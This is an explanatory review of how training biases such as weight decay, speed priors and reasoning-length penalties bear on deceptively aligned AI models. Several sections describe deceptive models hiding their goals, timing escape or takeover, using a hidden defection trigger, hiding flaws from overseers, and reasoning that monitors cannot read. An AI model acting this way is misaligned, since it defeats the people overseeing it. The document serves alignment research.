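The strongest recent evidence for weight decay comes from Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*. They studied methods that use masks, which mark the irrelevant parts of an image, to penalize a network for being sensitive to those parts. One of their data sets had handwritten digits with a small patch in a corner, whose shade revealed the label in training but not in testing. The worst-group accuracy of most methods barely changed as they removed masks from more of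 the training images, but accuracy fell quickly when they moved weight decay away from its tuned value. They suspect that weight decay actually controlled robustness to shortcuts in many earlier methods, or was at least indispensable.

One of the proposed methods was an exception. It did equally well on the digits without weight decay and collapsed only when it had no masks. On a harder set of skin images, the masks mattered somewhat more for most methods. Accuracy on the digits peaked at a particular strength of weight decay, so a designer would also need some disambiguating test to find that strength.

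The size of the shortcut may explain why L2 worked against it here but in its favor in the data of Puli and colleagues. In a linear model, a feature that appears with strength a on each of k inputs needs a weight of 1/(ka) on each one, for a total L2 penalty of 1/(ka²). At full strength, a patch covering 16 pixels would have a penalty of 1/16, and a digit covering 100 pixels would have a penalty of 1/100. L2 would favor the digit because it covers more of the image. The networks were not linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a designer should compare the total strength of the intended and unintended features before expecting L2 to help.

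### Grokking

Weight decay can change how a network solves a problem even after it gets every training example right. In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then improves on them sharply. Researchers often demonstrate this by training a network on part of the table for modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and testing it on the rest.

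*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay in grokking to competition between two mechanisms inside the network. One forms quickly and memorizes the training examples. The other forms slowly, but it generalizes to new examples and can produce equally confident outputs with smaller weights. Weight decay therefore gradually shifts the network from memorizing to generalizing.

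Whether weight decay favors memorizing or computing depends on the amount of data, because memorizing takes more weight with every additional example and computing does not. If, for illustration, memorizing takes 1 unit of squared weight per example and computing takes a fixed 500, weight decay favors memorizing with 300 training examples and computing with 1,000. Varma and colleagues predicted from this account that a network that had already grokked would lose its accuracy on new examples if it was trained further on a small enough data set, and their experiments confirmed this.

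Weight decay isn't the only possible cause of grokking. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) produced grokking without it. They found that rounding errors in the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities could stop learning before the network generalized, and that a more stable version of the function prevented this.

Grokking shows that a bias can replace one internal solution with another that fits the training data equally well. It gives less reason to expect a bias to favor the intended objective over a proxy. The bias works against memorizing because the penalty for memorizing grows with the amount of data, but running right in CoinRun takes the same mechanism for a thousand levels as for a hundred. More training levels of the same kind would not raise the penalty for running right relative to the penalty for pursuing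 the coin.

### The length of a goal

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a preference for short descriptions can favor proxies in learned optimizers, which are networks that search for plans scoring well on an internal objective. Their example is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, yet people mostly pursue other things, such as avoiding pain. A baby whose goal was to spread its genes would need a description of what genes are and how a stubbed toe affects their spread. Pain is much easier to specify because it is directly in the baby's sensory input. An objective defined in terms of a network's own inputs may likewise have a shorter description than one about the outside world.

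However, if a network already represents the intended objective as part of its knowledge of the world, its goal can be stored as a pointer to that concept instead of a full description. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits, however complicated the concept is. This weakens the argument that the intended objective must take a long description. It also weakens the hope that a length penalty would select that objective, since a pointer to paperclips would take about 20 bits too.

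A length penalty might also remove an unwanted goal from a deceptively aligned model during long training. Many different terminal goals (things a model wants for their own sake) would lead a deceptive model to the same good behavior, so the reward does not favor any particular one. If the model wants paperclips and a desire for staples would have a shorter description, the penalty should push the model toward staples. Dropping the separate goal and making high reward the terminal goal might shorten the description further. Proponents of this argument say that even a small difference in length would add up over a million episodes. They also say that reasoning from a separate goal to the need for high reward takes extra computation, so a preference for speed could push the same way.

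Critics doubt that replacing a deceptive model's terminal goal with reward would save any bits. A deceptive model doesn't have to store "get high reward", because it can derive this from its terminal goal whenever it plans. A model whose terminal goal is reward has to store a description of reward, or a pointer to one, in its weights, and that might take more bits than the original goal. A stored description would probably also be imperfect. A deceptive model that worked out which behavior is rewarded in each situation could then earn more reward, and the ordinary training loss would favor keeping the deception.

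Even if the argument is right about the direction of change, the model might not end up with the intended goal. It might settle on whichever unwanted goal is shortest to describe, and deception would then preserve that goal. If the reward has errors, a model that seeks reward for its own sake would exploit them.

The argument must also hold for the penalties engineers use in practice. With AdamW, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step removes one part in 100,000 of every weight. With no other updates, a weight would lose about 63% of its size in 100,000 steps and 99% in about 460,000, so training could plausibly last long enough to erase an unused goal. But a deceptive model uses its terminal goal, because it behaves well only to serve that goal. Shrinking the weights that encode the goal would make the model behave worse, and the loss gradient would restore them.

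Weight decay could remove the goal only if training had a path along which a direct drive toward reward grew and the old goal faded while the model kept behaving well. Grokking is a partial precedent, because a new mechanism can replace an old one while performance on the training data stays perfect. But in grokking, the new mechanism produces its outputs with a smaller weight norm than the old one. Nobody has established that a direct drive toward reward would do the same, and a difference in description length would not be enough to show it.

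## The argument that penalizing computation disfavors deception

A deceptive model may have a short description and still need more computation than an honest one, because it has to work out why good behavior would serve its own goal. Some alignment researchers therefore hope that a penalty on computation, called a speed prior, would make training less likely to produce deceptive models. The researchers who developed this argument reasoned about hypothetical programs. They did not measure how much extra computation a deceptive model uses, or train networks under such a penalty to see whether deception became rarer.

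### From predicting data to preventing deception

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the speed prior between 2000 and 2002 as a way to predict data. It modifies an older theory by Ray Solomonoff, in which a program of l bits has a prior weight of 2^(−l), however long it runs. Schmidhuber's prior also roughly halves a program's weight each time its running time doubles. In a common simplification, a program of l bits that runs for t steps has a penalty of l + log₂ t bits. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps and a 25-bit program that takes 32 steps therefore have the same penalty of 30 bits.

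Writers on alignment use the term more broadly. Evan Hubinger (2022), in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, applies it to any prior that penalizes the number of steps a program takes, usually along with the program's length. He also includes priors on circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output.

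The argument about deception needs a penalty closer to a fixed amount per step than to the simplified version of Schmidhuber's prior. Suppose that an honest program takes 10,000 steps and that deception would add 10. Under the simplified prior, the extra steps add a penalty of log₂(1.001), or about 0.0014 bits, which shifts the odds by a tenth of a percent. If designers instead penalize every step by a fixed amount c, deception adds 10c to the penalty, and they can raise c until that matters.

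### An honest model and two deceptive ones

To do well in training, honest and deceptive models both have to work out how to do the task. A deceptive model also has to recognize that it is in training, infer what training rewards, and conclude that earning the reward now will help its own goal later. This extra reasoning takes computation and earns no additional reward, so if the two models perform equally well, a penalty on computation should favor the honest one. In 2022, proponents conjectured, without a proof, that on tasks that do not require deception, the fastest program that reaches a given level of performance is not deceptive.

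Since training also tends to favor short descriptions, proponents have compared three hypothetical designs on both speed and simplicity:

- The honest design stores a goal that fits the training reward and pursues it directly.
- The simple deceptive design stores only the shortest possible goal. In every episode it works out afresh that it needs to pass training and what training rewards.
- The fast deceptive design stores both goals, along with a test for whether it has left training. The test might be whether anyone has found the factors of a number far too large for present computers to factor. Until then, it pursues the rewarded goal directly.

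The fast deceptive design needs slightly more bits and steps than the honest one because it has to store an extra goal and run an extra test. The simple deceptive design is harder to rule out. Suppose it uses B fewer bits than the honest design but takes D more steps. If training applies a penalty of b per bit and c per step, the penalties favor the honest design only when cD is greater than bB.

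Proponents expect this condition to hold for most reasonable weightings of description length and computation. Rediscovering a fact means searching through wrong candidates every time, so storing it should usually incur a smaller total penalty. They cite chess programs, which need exponentially more computing power to match a few years' improvement in the built-in rules of thumb. They admit that the intuition is vague. Hubinger is more doubtful, because it is hard to know whether the honest model's shorter running time would outweigh its longer description. Penalizing circuit size would remove the need to choose the two weights, since the number of gates reflects both length and computation. But he knows of no reason why the resulting balance would be right.

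Even if the condition holds, the argument covers only some of the ways deception can arise. A model might acquire an unintended goal early in training, before it understands its situation, and later protect that goal by behaving well. Proponents set this case aside and address only deception that training favors because it is compact.

The comparison also seems to assume that a model's planning ability is a separate part that can work with any goal. A critic doubted that gradient descent builds models this way. The maze network gives that doubt some support, because it had no separate part for its goal. A proponent answered that the argument would be stronger if goals were large collections of habits and rules of thumb, because a second collection would take even more space.

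The same critic gave the example of a model trained to guard diamonds while its designers judge it through cameras. The model might learn to fool the cameras, which would be dishonest. But it would be seeking the reward directly, with no other goal to hide, so it would do no extra reasoning for a penalty on computation to discourage. The proponent agreed that the argument does not apply to such a model.

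### Limits on the maximum and on the average

Penalizing the average number of steps a program takes can disfavor deception that a penalty on the maximum would miss. Suppose that four training tasks take an honest program 20, 40, 60 and 100 steps, and that a deceptive program spends 5 extra steps on each of the first three. Both programs have a maximum of 100, so a penalty on the maximum doesn't distinguish them. But the deceptive program's average is 58.75, compared with 55 for the honest one. Proponents therefore prefer to penalize the average, so that extra steps on easy tasks are penalized too.

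In theory, designers could penalize computation by searching first among programs with a very low limit on average computation, then raising the limit slowly until a program performs well. The first program to succeed would probably have little computation to spare for anything else. However, the increases have to be small. If designers can only add computation by running a 10,000-step network one more time, each increase leaves ample room for 10 steps of deceptive reasoning.

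### How much extra reasoning deception takes

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) divides the extra reasoning into three kinds. A deceptive model has to decide to do well in training for the sake of its own goal. It has to check whether the time has come to escape or take over. In the meantime, it may also choose to undermine its overseers, for instance by hiding flaws in the code it writes, and then has to work out how to avoid getting caught.

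Carlsmith thinks the first kind could be easy for a sophisticated model. The second could take a lot of thought if people keep setting traps, such as false opportunities to escape. He compares it to deciding when to attempt a coup in a surveillance state whose police constantly try to trick people into revealing themselves. A model that checks for opportunities too often does worse at its task, and one that waits too long may help people build the safeguards that stop it. Undermining its overseers would take still more reasoning, but a deceptive model can avoid this by behaving exactly like an honest one until an opportunity arrives.

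Carlsmith compares the extra computation deception requires with the parameters (weights) a simpler goal saves. He imagines a network that performs at most 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If deciding to be deceptive takes at least 10 of them, and work on the task can't begin until then, deception uses about 0.1% of the available computation. He also assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth (0.0001%) of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. For the simpler goal to make up for the slower reasoning, a given percentage of parameters would have to matter 1,000 times as much as the same percentage of computation. He thinks this is unlikely, though he calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

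The two percentages have no common unit, and the gap between them depends on the model deciding again for every input. If it instead decides once and reuses the conclusion over 1,000 runs of the network, the 10 steps make up 0.0001% of the computation, and the thousandfold gap disappears. A network might also reason about deception in parallel with its work on the task, in which case the decision would add no sequential steps.

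As Carlsmith notes, storing the conclusion "do well in training" takes up space, so the model saves some computation but needs a longer description. Gradient descent might keep the stored conclusion, which produces the good behavior, and discard the goal from which the model first derived it. That would replace the deceptive goal with a direct drive toward reward, as in the argument about description length.

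Deception could require even less extra computation. *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors* (2022) points out that, at its simplest, the decision whether to defect could be made by a single gate whose output is always "false" in training and becomes "true" in deployment. A penalty on the number of gates would barely discourage this. The post therefore considers penalizing gates whose output never changes during training. Such gates are a more specific sign of deception than the amount of computation, but this penalty wouldn't catch a decision spread over many gates that are also active for other reasons.

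Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning probably disfavors deception more than a simpler goal favors it. But he thinks both effects could easily be "in the noise" compared with the effects of choices such as how much space a model gets for written reasoning or when training stops. Training would have to optimize very hard to be sensitive to a saving of 0.1%.

### Fast programs that search for other programs

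Even if the fastest program that solves a task directly is honest, the fastest way to solve a varied set of tasks may be to search for a suitable program for each one. Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the program such a search finds may not be fast. A search finishes soonest if it returns whatever program is easiest to find, and short programs are generally easier to find than fast ones. Penalizing the outer program's computation could therefore make the inner search favor simple programs, with whatever tendency toward deception that brings.

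His argument is a conditional proof. He assumes that the fastest search procedure for some set of tasks produces a deceptive model on at least one of them. He uses this assumption to construct a single task whose smallest possible circuit has to run the same search and so can behave deceptively. If the assumption is true, the conjecture that the fastest program is never deceptive fails for at least some tasks. The proof does not show that the assumption is true, or that ordinary tasks resemble the constructed one.

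Researchers have tried to fix this by looking for a speed prior that passes itself on, so that the fastest outer program would also search for fast inner programs. One toy model cycled through an ever-growing list of programs, running each for a few steps at a time. Its results varied too erratically with the settings to suggest a general solution. Hubinger defends speed priors by noting that a simplicity prior has a similar weakness, because the simplest search procedure does not necessarily use the same standard of simplicity as the process that selected it.

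### When the proxy is faster

The honest design in these comparisons may still have the wrong goal. Its goal fits the training reward but could be either the intended objective or a proxy, and a proxy often takes less computation to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues describe proxies as a form of precomputation. In their example from human evolution, a person who dislikes pain doesn't have to work out how a stubbed toe affects the spread of their genes.

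Hubinger and colleagues call a time penalty a "double-edged sword". It might make learned optimizers less likely, because it favors building useful rules of thumb into the model during training over leaving the model to search for plans. That would reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, which requires a learned optimizer. But if one arises anyway, the penalty could favor a proxy objective that would otherwise have lost to the intended one.

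A small example with invented numbers shows both effects. If deception takes d extra steps and each step costs c, the penalty gives an honest model an advantage of cd. This has to exceed any advantage that deception has in fit or simplicity. Let d be 10 and let deception's advantage be 3 units, so that the honest model comes out ahead only when c is above 0.3. Now add an honest model that pursues a proxy, takes 4 steps fewer than the one with the intended objective, and is otherwise equal to it. Treating the penalty as a Bayesian prior gives these probabilities:

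| Price per step (c) | Intended objective | Deceptive model | Honest proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| 0.3 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 62.4% |
| 0.5 | 11.7% | 1.6% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 1.8% | under 0.01% | 98.2% |

The penalty nearly eliminates deception, but most of the probability goes to the proxy. The intended objective never gets above about 19%, and raising the penalty above 0.3 makes it less likely. Designers who tested only for deception would see steady improvement down the table. They might still prefer a model that openly pursues the proxy to a deceptive one, since it would not try to hide its goal from their tests.

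Hubinger gives an example of a faster rule that fits the training data but fails elsewhere. Suppose a model has to predict how balls bounce in a box, and in training the balls collide almost only with their near neighbors. With 100 balls, checking every pair takes 4,950 checks. If each ball has six neighbors, checking only neighboring pairs takes 300. A speed prior favors checking only neighbors, which fails once the balls mix. A simplicity prior favors checking every pair, because that rule needs no exception for distant balls. Training data with enough mixing would remove the problem, but then the data, rather than the prior, would rule out the faster rule.

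Whether deception is slower can also depend on how capable the model is. Paul Christiano and colleagues, quoted in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, considered how to train a model to report truthfully what it knows. A truthful reporter would look up the answer in the model's own computations and translate it into human terms. An untruthful one could earn the same reward in training by simulating what a human observer would conclude. The researchers hoped that a penalty on computation would favor the truthful reporter, because the simulation has to run through the observer's whole picture of the world to answer even one question. But translation takes more computation as the model's own picture of the world grows, so simulating the human could be faster for a model that knows far more than people do. Christiano and colleagues thought the truthful reporter might still keep its advantage in practice,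 since neither reporter could perform its calculations perfectly with limited computation. Hubinger considers that argument very fragile.

### Whether a speed penalty would cost too much capability

Hubinger agrees that a preference for speed would count against deception. His main practical objection is that a strong speed bias would not be competitive, meaning that developers who used it would get noticeably worse models. He raises this objection even though his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) presents deceptive alignment as the default outcome of training.

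His evidence comes from experiments on double descent, in which networks' accuracy on new data first improves with size, then gets worse, then improves again. Accuracy is especially poor at about the size where networks first fit the training data perfectly. If a network's size stands for the computation it needs, then choosing the fastest network that fits the training data means choosing one of about that size. An extreme preference for speed could also lead to a lookup table, which stores the training answers and can't answer new inputs.

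A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* disputes the link between size and speed. The double descent experiments varied the networks' width (the number of units in each layer) but not their depth. Wider networks perform more operations but can do them in parallel, so the number of sequential steps hardly changed. According to Carlsmith, Rohin Shah argued that current models don't fit their training data perfectly, so the poor results at that threshold may not apply to them. Proponents add that developers already want to save computation and that a moderate preference for speed might reduce accuracy only slightly. Hubinger himself sees a reason for hope in the human brain, which has a great deal of memory and computes slowly in sequence, yet is clearly capable.

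If Carlsmith is right that the burden of deception's extra reasoning already outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, designers might need only a mild penalty on computation. Some measures, such as limiting a model's computation, come close to using a less capable model. Designers could also make deception require more reasoning, without changing the model's speed, by making their traps harder to recognize.

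Hubinger responds to the double descent objection by proposing to penalize only depth. Scaling experiments have found that networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so a heavy penalty on depth need not reduce accuracy much. Those experiments did not measure honesty, however, and penalizing only depth gives up some of the original penalty's protection against deception. A depth limit caps the maximum number of steps, which leaves spare steps for deceptive reasoning on easy tasks. It also does not prevent a wide network from reasoning deceptively in parallel with its work on the task.

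## Ponder costs, depth limits and length penalties in practice

Engineers have penalized computation in neural networks that can stop early, mainly to save time and hardware. Their experiments show how such a penalty can change the solution a network learns, but they did not test which goal an agent pursues.

### Learning when to stop

In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) let a recurrent network repeat its update several times on the same input. After each repetition, an extra unit outputs a halting score between 0 and 1, and the network stops once the scores add up to at least 0.99. Its answer is a weighted average of the answers from all repetitions. Each repetition's weight is its halting score, except that the last one gets whatever weight is needed to bring the total to 1.

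The ponder cost is the number of repetitions plus that remaining weight. Suppose the scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. They add up to 0.7 after two repetitions and 1.3 after three, so the network stops after the third. The weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the ponder cost is 3 + 0.3 = 3.3. Graves multiplied this cost by a time penalty, τ, and added it to the training loss.

The number of repetitions changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, but the remaining weight changes smoothly. Raising the first score to 0.4 reduces the remaining weight to 0.1 and the ponder cost to 3.1. If the second score then rises to 0.6, the scores add up to 1 after two repetitions, so the model skips the third and the cost falls to 2.6.

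In one experiment, networks had to tell whether a list of up to 64 numbers, each 1 or −1, contained an odd number of 1s. Networks that could make only one pass through their single hidden layer got almost 40% of the lists wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With adaptive computation time and a τ of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. A tight limit on depth can therefore keep a network from learning the right solution.

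When the penalty was low, the networks that solved the task varied widely in how long they ran, so training could arrive at many correct solutions. Graves suspects that higher penalties led networks to process larger chunks of the list at each step and then combine the results, which would be a different algorithm for the same task. He found that the networks' behavior was quite sensitive to τ and that there was no obvious way to choose τ.

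Graves also describes a failed version of the penalty, which treated each halting score as the probability of stopping at that repetition and penalized the expected number of repetitions. Networks learned to run for much longer than the penalty registered. For example, a network could set its first score to 0.98, just under the threshold, the next eight to 0 and the tenth to 1. The expected number of repetitions would be 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, but the network would always run ten. The tenth answer would have a weight of only 0.02, but the network would make its values large enough to dominate the average. If a designer used such a penalty against deception, the penalty could fall while the extra reasoning continued.

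Later work applied the ponder cost to other kinds of networks. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) used it to control how many layers an image network runs. *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (2023) combined it with recurrent vision networks and reported that these networks adjusted their computation to difficulty levels absent from training.

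*PonderNet* (2021) averages the losses of the answers instead of the answers themselves, weighting the loss at each step by the probability that the network halts there. This should prevent the trick that Graves found, because a bad first answer with a weight of 0.98 would make up most of the loss, however large the numbers in the tenth answer were.

PonderNet's regularizer is a KL term that measures how far the network's halting probabilities are from a geometric distribution, which has the same chance of stopping at every step. If that chance is 20%, the distribution averages about five steps. The KL term is then 1.6 (−ln 0.2) for a network that always stops at the first step, 2.5 for one that always stops at the fifth, and 3.6 for one that always stops at the tenth. Among networks with a fixed stopping point, each extra step therefore adds the same amount, 0.22, as the argument about deception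 requires. But the term is zero for a network that stops at random according to the distribution. The term is meant to encourage networks to try different numbers of steps as well as to keep them near the chosen average, so it isn't purely a preference for speed.

The method can also be unstable. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tested a PonderNet-style objective on transformers that run the same layers repeatedly to add binary numbers. On inputs unlike those in training, transformers trained with this objective were less accurate than ones that learned when to stop by reinforcement learning, and their accuracy varied more from run to run. They were also sensitive to the order of the training data and often stopped at nearly the same depth every time. The objective gives more training weight to depths where the network is likely to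 stop, which may reinforce whatever depth it favors early on. Chance differences in training could then influence the depth more than the average the designers chose.

### Whether shallow solutions are the intended ones

Two methods for reducing image classifiers' reliance on shortcuts treat shallow solutions in nearly opposite ways. In *OccamNets*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022) built classifiers biased toward using as few layers as possible. They argue that ordinary networks use every feature that helps in training, including misleading ones, whereas a simpler solution would use only the object's shape. An OccamNet has exits at several depths, each with a gate that learns to predict whether that exit's answer is correct. The network uses the answer from the first exit whose gate gives a probability of at least 0.5. A separate penalty discourages each exit from using many parts of the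 image.

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, assume instead that features available in early layers tend to be shortcuts and that they crowd out more complex features. Their method attaches a small auxiliary network partway through the main one and trains it to predict the label from the features at that point. At regular intervals, the method freezes the auxiliary network and changes the main network's early layers to push the auxiliary predictions toward uniform guesses, so the later layers have to rely on other features.

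Shrestha and colleagues report their largest gain on Biased MNIST, a set of images of digits. Six misleading features, such as the digit's color and the background texture, each match the digit in 95% of the training images. On test images without these correlations, an ordinary network was right 36.8% of the time and the OccamNet 65.0%. On COCO-on-Places, where objects appear on misleading backgrounds, accuracy rose from 35.6% to 43.4%. The OccamNet did slightly worse on 100 classes of ordinary photographs, where the right label was among its top five guesses 92.1% of the time, compared with 92.6% for the ordinary network.

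Tiwari and Shenoy tested the sieve on digits whose color and shape both predicted the label without exception in training, which is closer to the situation in CoinRun. When they randomized the colors, the ordinary network was right 57.0% of the time, barely better than chance, and the sieved network 99.5%. The sieve performed much worse on a harder task, with images that each combined a digit with a photograph of a car or truck. When they randomized the digits, accuracy was 62.4% with the sieve and 58.1% without it. When they randomized the photographs instead, the sieved network did no better than chance, so the sieve had removed the shortcut, but the network had learned little about the photographs.

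Both studies used Biased Action Recognition (BAR), a set of photographs in which each human activity appears against typical backgrounds in training and different ones in testing:

| Study and images used for tuning | Ordinary training | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and colleagues | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| Tiwari and Shenoy, tuned on training images | 35.3% | 65.8% |
| Tiwari and Shenoy, tuned on test images | 51.9% | 72.1% |

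The OccamNet's gain was smaller than the usual variation between its runs. One likely reason is that BAR's training set has no exceptions to the link between background and label. An exit that used only the background could classify every training image correctly, so its gate would not learn to send images deeper into the network. But the table doesn't give a clean comparison of the two methods, because the results of ordinary training varied by over 16 points depending on which images were used for tuning.

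The two designs are also more alike than their descriptions suggest. Shrestha and colleagues deliberately train the shallowest exit to concentrate on images that are already easy for it, which amplifies its reliance on shortcuts, and they don't use that exit on new images. It is also unclear whether shallow answers caused the OccamNet's gains. Keeping only the last exit cut the network's accuracy on Biased MNIST to 35.9%, but this also removed the training signal that the other exits gave to the middle layers. Removing the penalty on image parts cut accuracy to 48.2%.

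Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that a simple feature may be the right one to use. To show this, they tuned the sieve on images in which only color predicted the label. The sieved network then relied on color and was right 99.6% of the time when the shapes were random. The tuning images served as a disambiguating test and determined which feature the network learned. Shrestha and colleagues also tuned their networks on unbiased images for the two data sets where they report clear gains. The main evidence that such a test isn't always necessary comes from BAR, where the sieve reached 65.8% with tuning images that had the same misleading backgrounds as the training set. Even there, the sieve helped because the early features happened to be the misleading ones.

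### Thinking time and planning in Sokoban

In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied recurrent Sokoban agents that update their internal state several times before each move. They gave trained agents extra thinking time by making them stand still for the first few steps of a level.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that extra thinking time helped most on levels with long solutions and levels where short-sighted early moves caused trouble. This is probably because the agent had time to develop a full plan before it could accidentally block its own way. Most of the benefit emerged in the first 70 million steps of training. It grew a little more until 200 million steps, then stopped growing on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones.

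*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observed the plans more directly, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes extracted the agent's plan for each square of the board after each of the 15 internal updates during five extra steps. Across 1,000 episodes, the plan gradually improved in every layer.

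These results suggest that penalizing computation could make an agent more short-sighted without changing its goal. That would fit the prediction by Hubinger and colleagues that a time penalty makes learned optimizers less likely. It would also make the agent worse at the levels that need planning. The evidence is indirect because the researchers gave more time to already trained agents and did not train any under a time penalty.

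### Penalizing the length of written reasoning

Language models now do much of their reasoning in a chain of thought, the text they write before giving an answer. Developers want to shorten this text because every token (a word or part of a word) takes computation to produce. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to shorten it in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They used reinforcement learning to train three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition mathematics problems.

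- ThinkPrune cuts off each response at a fixed length and rewards it only if a correct answer has appeared by then. Responses already under the limit gain nothing from becoming shorter.
- L1 gives the model a target length in the prompt and subtracts a penalty for every token above or below it.
- The group length penalty compares several responses to the same problem. It gives correct responses extra reward for being shorter than the others and takes reward away for being longer.

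These methods trade accuracy against length differently. Under L1 with a penalty of 0.001 per token (an invented figure), a correct answer 1,500 tokens over the target would score 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, less than the 0 for a wrong answer of the right length. Under the group length penalty, if three correct responses take 400, 700 and 1,000 tokens, their length terms are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, each then multiplied by a weight β. Wrong answers never get a positive length term, so with β below 2 the longest correct answer still scores higher than any wrong one. Length then affects only the ranking among equally correct responses to a problem. Even so, a model rewarded for brevity on easy problems could also be too brief on hard ones and make mistakes.

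All three methods shortened the models' reasoning, in some cases by 70% or more. Lewis-Lim and colleagues then tested the models on decisions unrelated to mathematics, such as predicting diabetes from patient records. The training had also changed how Olmo3-7B made decisions. Before training, it answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. After L1 training, with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of samples for diabetic glucose, about half for prediabetic glucose and a quarter for normal glucose. In its reasoning, it still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor.

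This example shows a loss of faithfulness, which the researchers measured by testing whether reading a model's reasoning helped other models predict its answers to similar questions. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. Olmo3-7B's reasoning originally provided 38.4% of the possible improvement in prediction, but only about 21% after L1 shortened it by about 70%. Most of the loss came from less consistent answers, which no explanation could have made predictable. But on Qwen3-8B, the group length penalty shortened the reasoning by 65% and raised faithfulness from 29.8% to 33.1%.

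The main comparison was with the models before this training, so training on mathematics might have caused part of the change even without a length penalty. The results do suggest that the form of the penalty matters, since the three methods shared the same training setup and had different effects.

The researchers also scored each model from 0 to 1 on monitorability, which is whether someone reading only the reasoning can tell that an outside influence changed the answer. When the influence was the user's known opinions, no model's score fell by more than 0.08, because even very short reasoning usually mentioned those opinions. When it was a misleading hint in a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favored a wrong answer, most scores fell only slightly. But with L1's tightest target, 512 tokens, they fell by more than 0.2 on all three models. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning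 the hint, while Qwen3-4B often still mentioned it, but as confirmation of its own medical argument. The losses depended more on how far training had shortened a model's reasoning than on its final length.

The earlier results that Lewis-Lim and colleagues review are also mixed. MacDermott and colleagues found in 2025 that a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, although some models learned to plan their reward hacking in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues found in 2026 that a length penalty reduced monitorability in toy tasks.

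A penalty on tokens applies to written reasoning but not to reasoning inside the network's layers, so it could discourage the reasoning that overseers can read. Designers worried about deception would therefore need to limit how much a model can work out without writing it down.

### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure that amount. It describes a model as a circuit of simple operations, most of which combine two numbers, and marks the points where the model's state is interpretable, such as the tokens it writes. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that doesn't pass through one of these points. Because many circuits can compute the same function, the definition uses the one with the least depth. Finding that circuit is usually intractable,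 so researchers calculate an upper bound.

They illustrate the calculation with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, which takes two steps. In the second layer, the multiplications take one step, adding four numbers in pairs takes two, and the activation takes one, for a total of four. The output takes one step of multiplication and two of addition. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The measure counts only sequential steps, so operations that can run in parallel add no extra depth.

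The upper bound for Google's open Gemma 3 models ranges from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers in each internal state and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the width adds only 240, but doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Changes in architecture can have much larger effects. Running the whole network k times before each token multiplies the depth by k. If a model feeds its internal state back to itself for 1,000 steps instead of writing tokens, its depth is 1,000 times that of a single pass.

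A model's opaque serial depth depends heavily on which states count as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, which revises a whole block of text over up to 48 steps, passes numerical vectors from one step to the next along with the tokens. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if those vectors are opaque and 1.1 times if they are interpretable. They could reduce the vectors to a few likely tokens at each position without harming performance, and most of the likeliest tokens were guesses at the final text. These findings support the lower figure for this model, though they warn that different training could make a similar model much less transparent.

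Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule for deciding, before training begins, whether a model's tokens count as interpretable. They do if the model first learned them by imitating human-understandable material, designers haven't added new symbols without human meanings, and nothing has directly changed the model to treat them as another kind of data. Tokens keep this status under ordinary reinforcement learning, even if a strong length penalty makes the text illegible, so developers still need to check separately whether they can read and trust the reasoning.

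Computational depth is already relevant to current systems. OpenAI has reported that reasoning in GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than in its earlier models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed to the decline in monitorability, but they say the cause is unclear.

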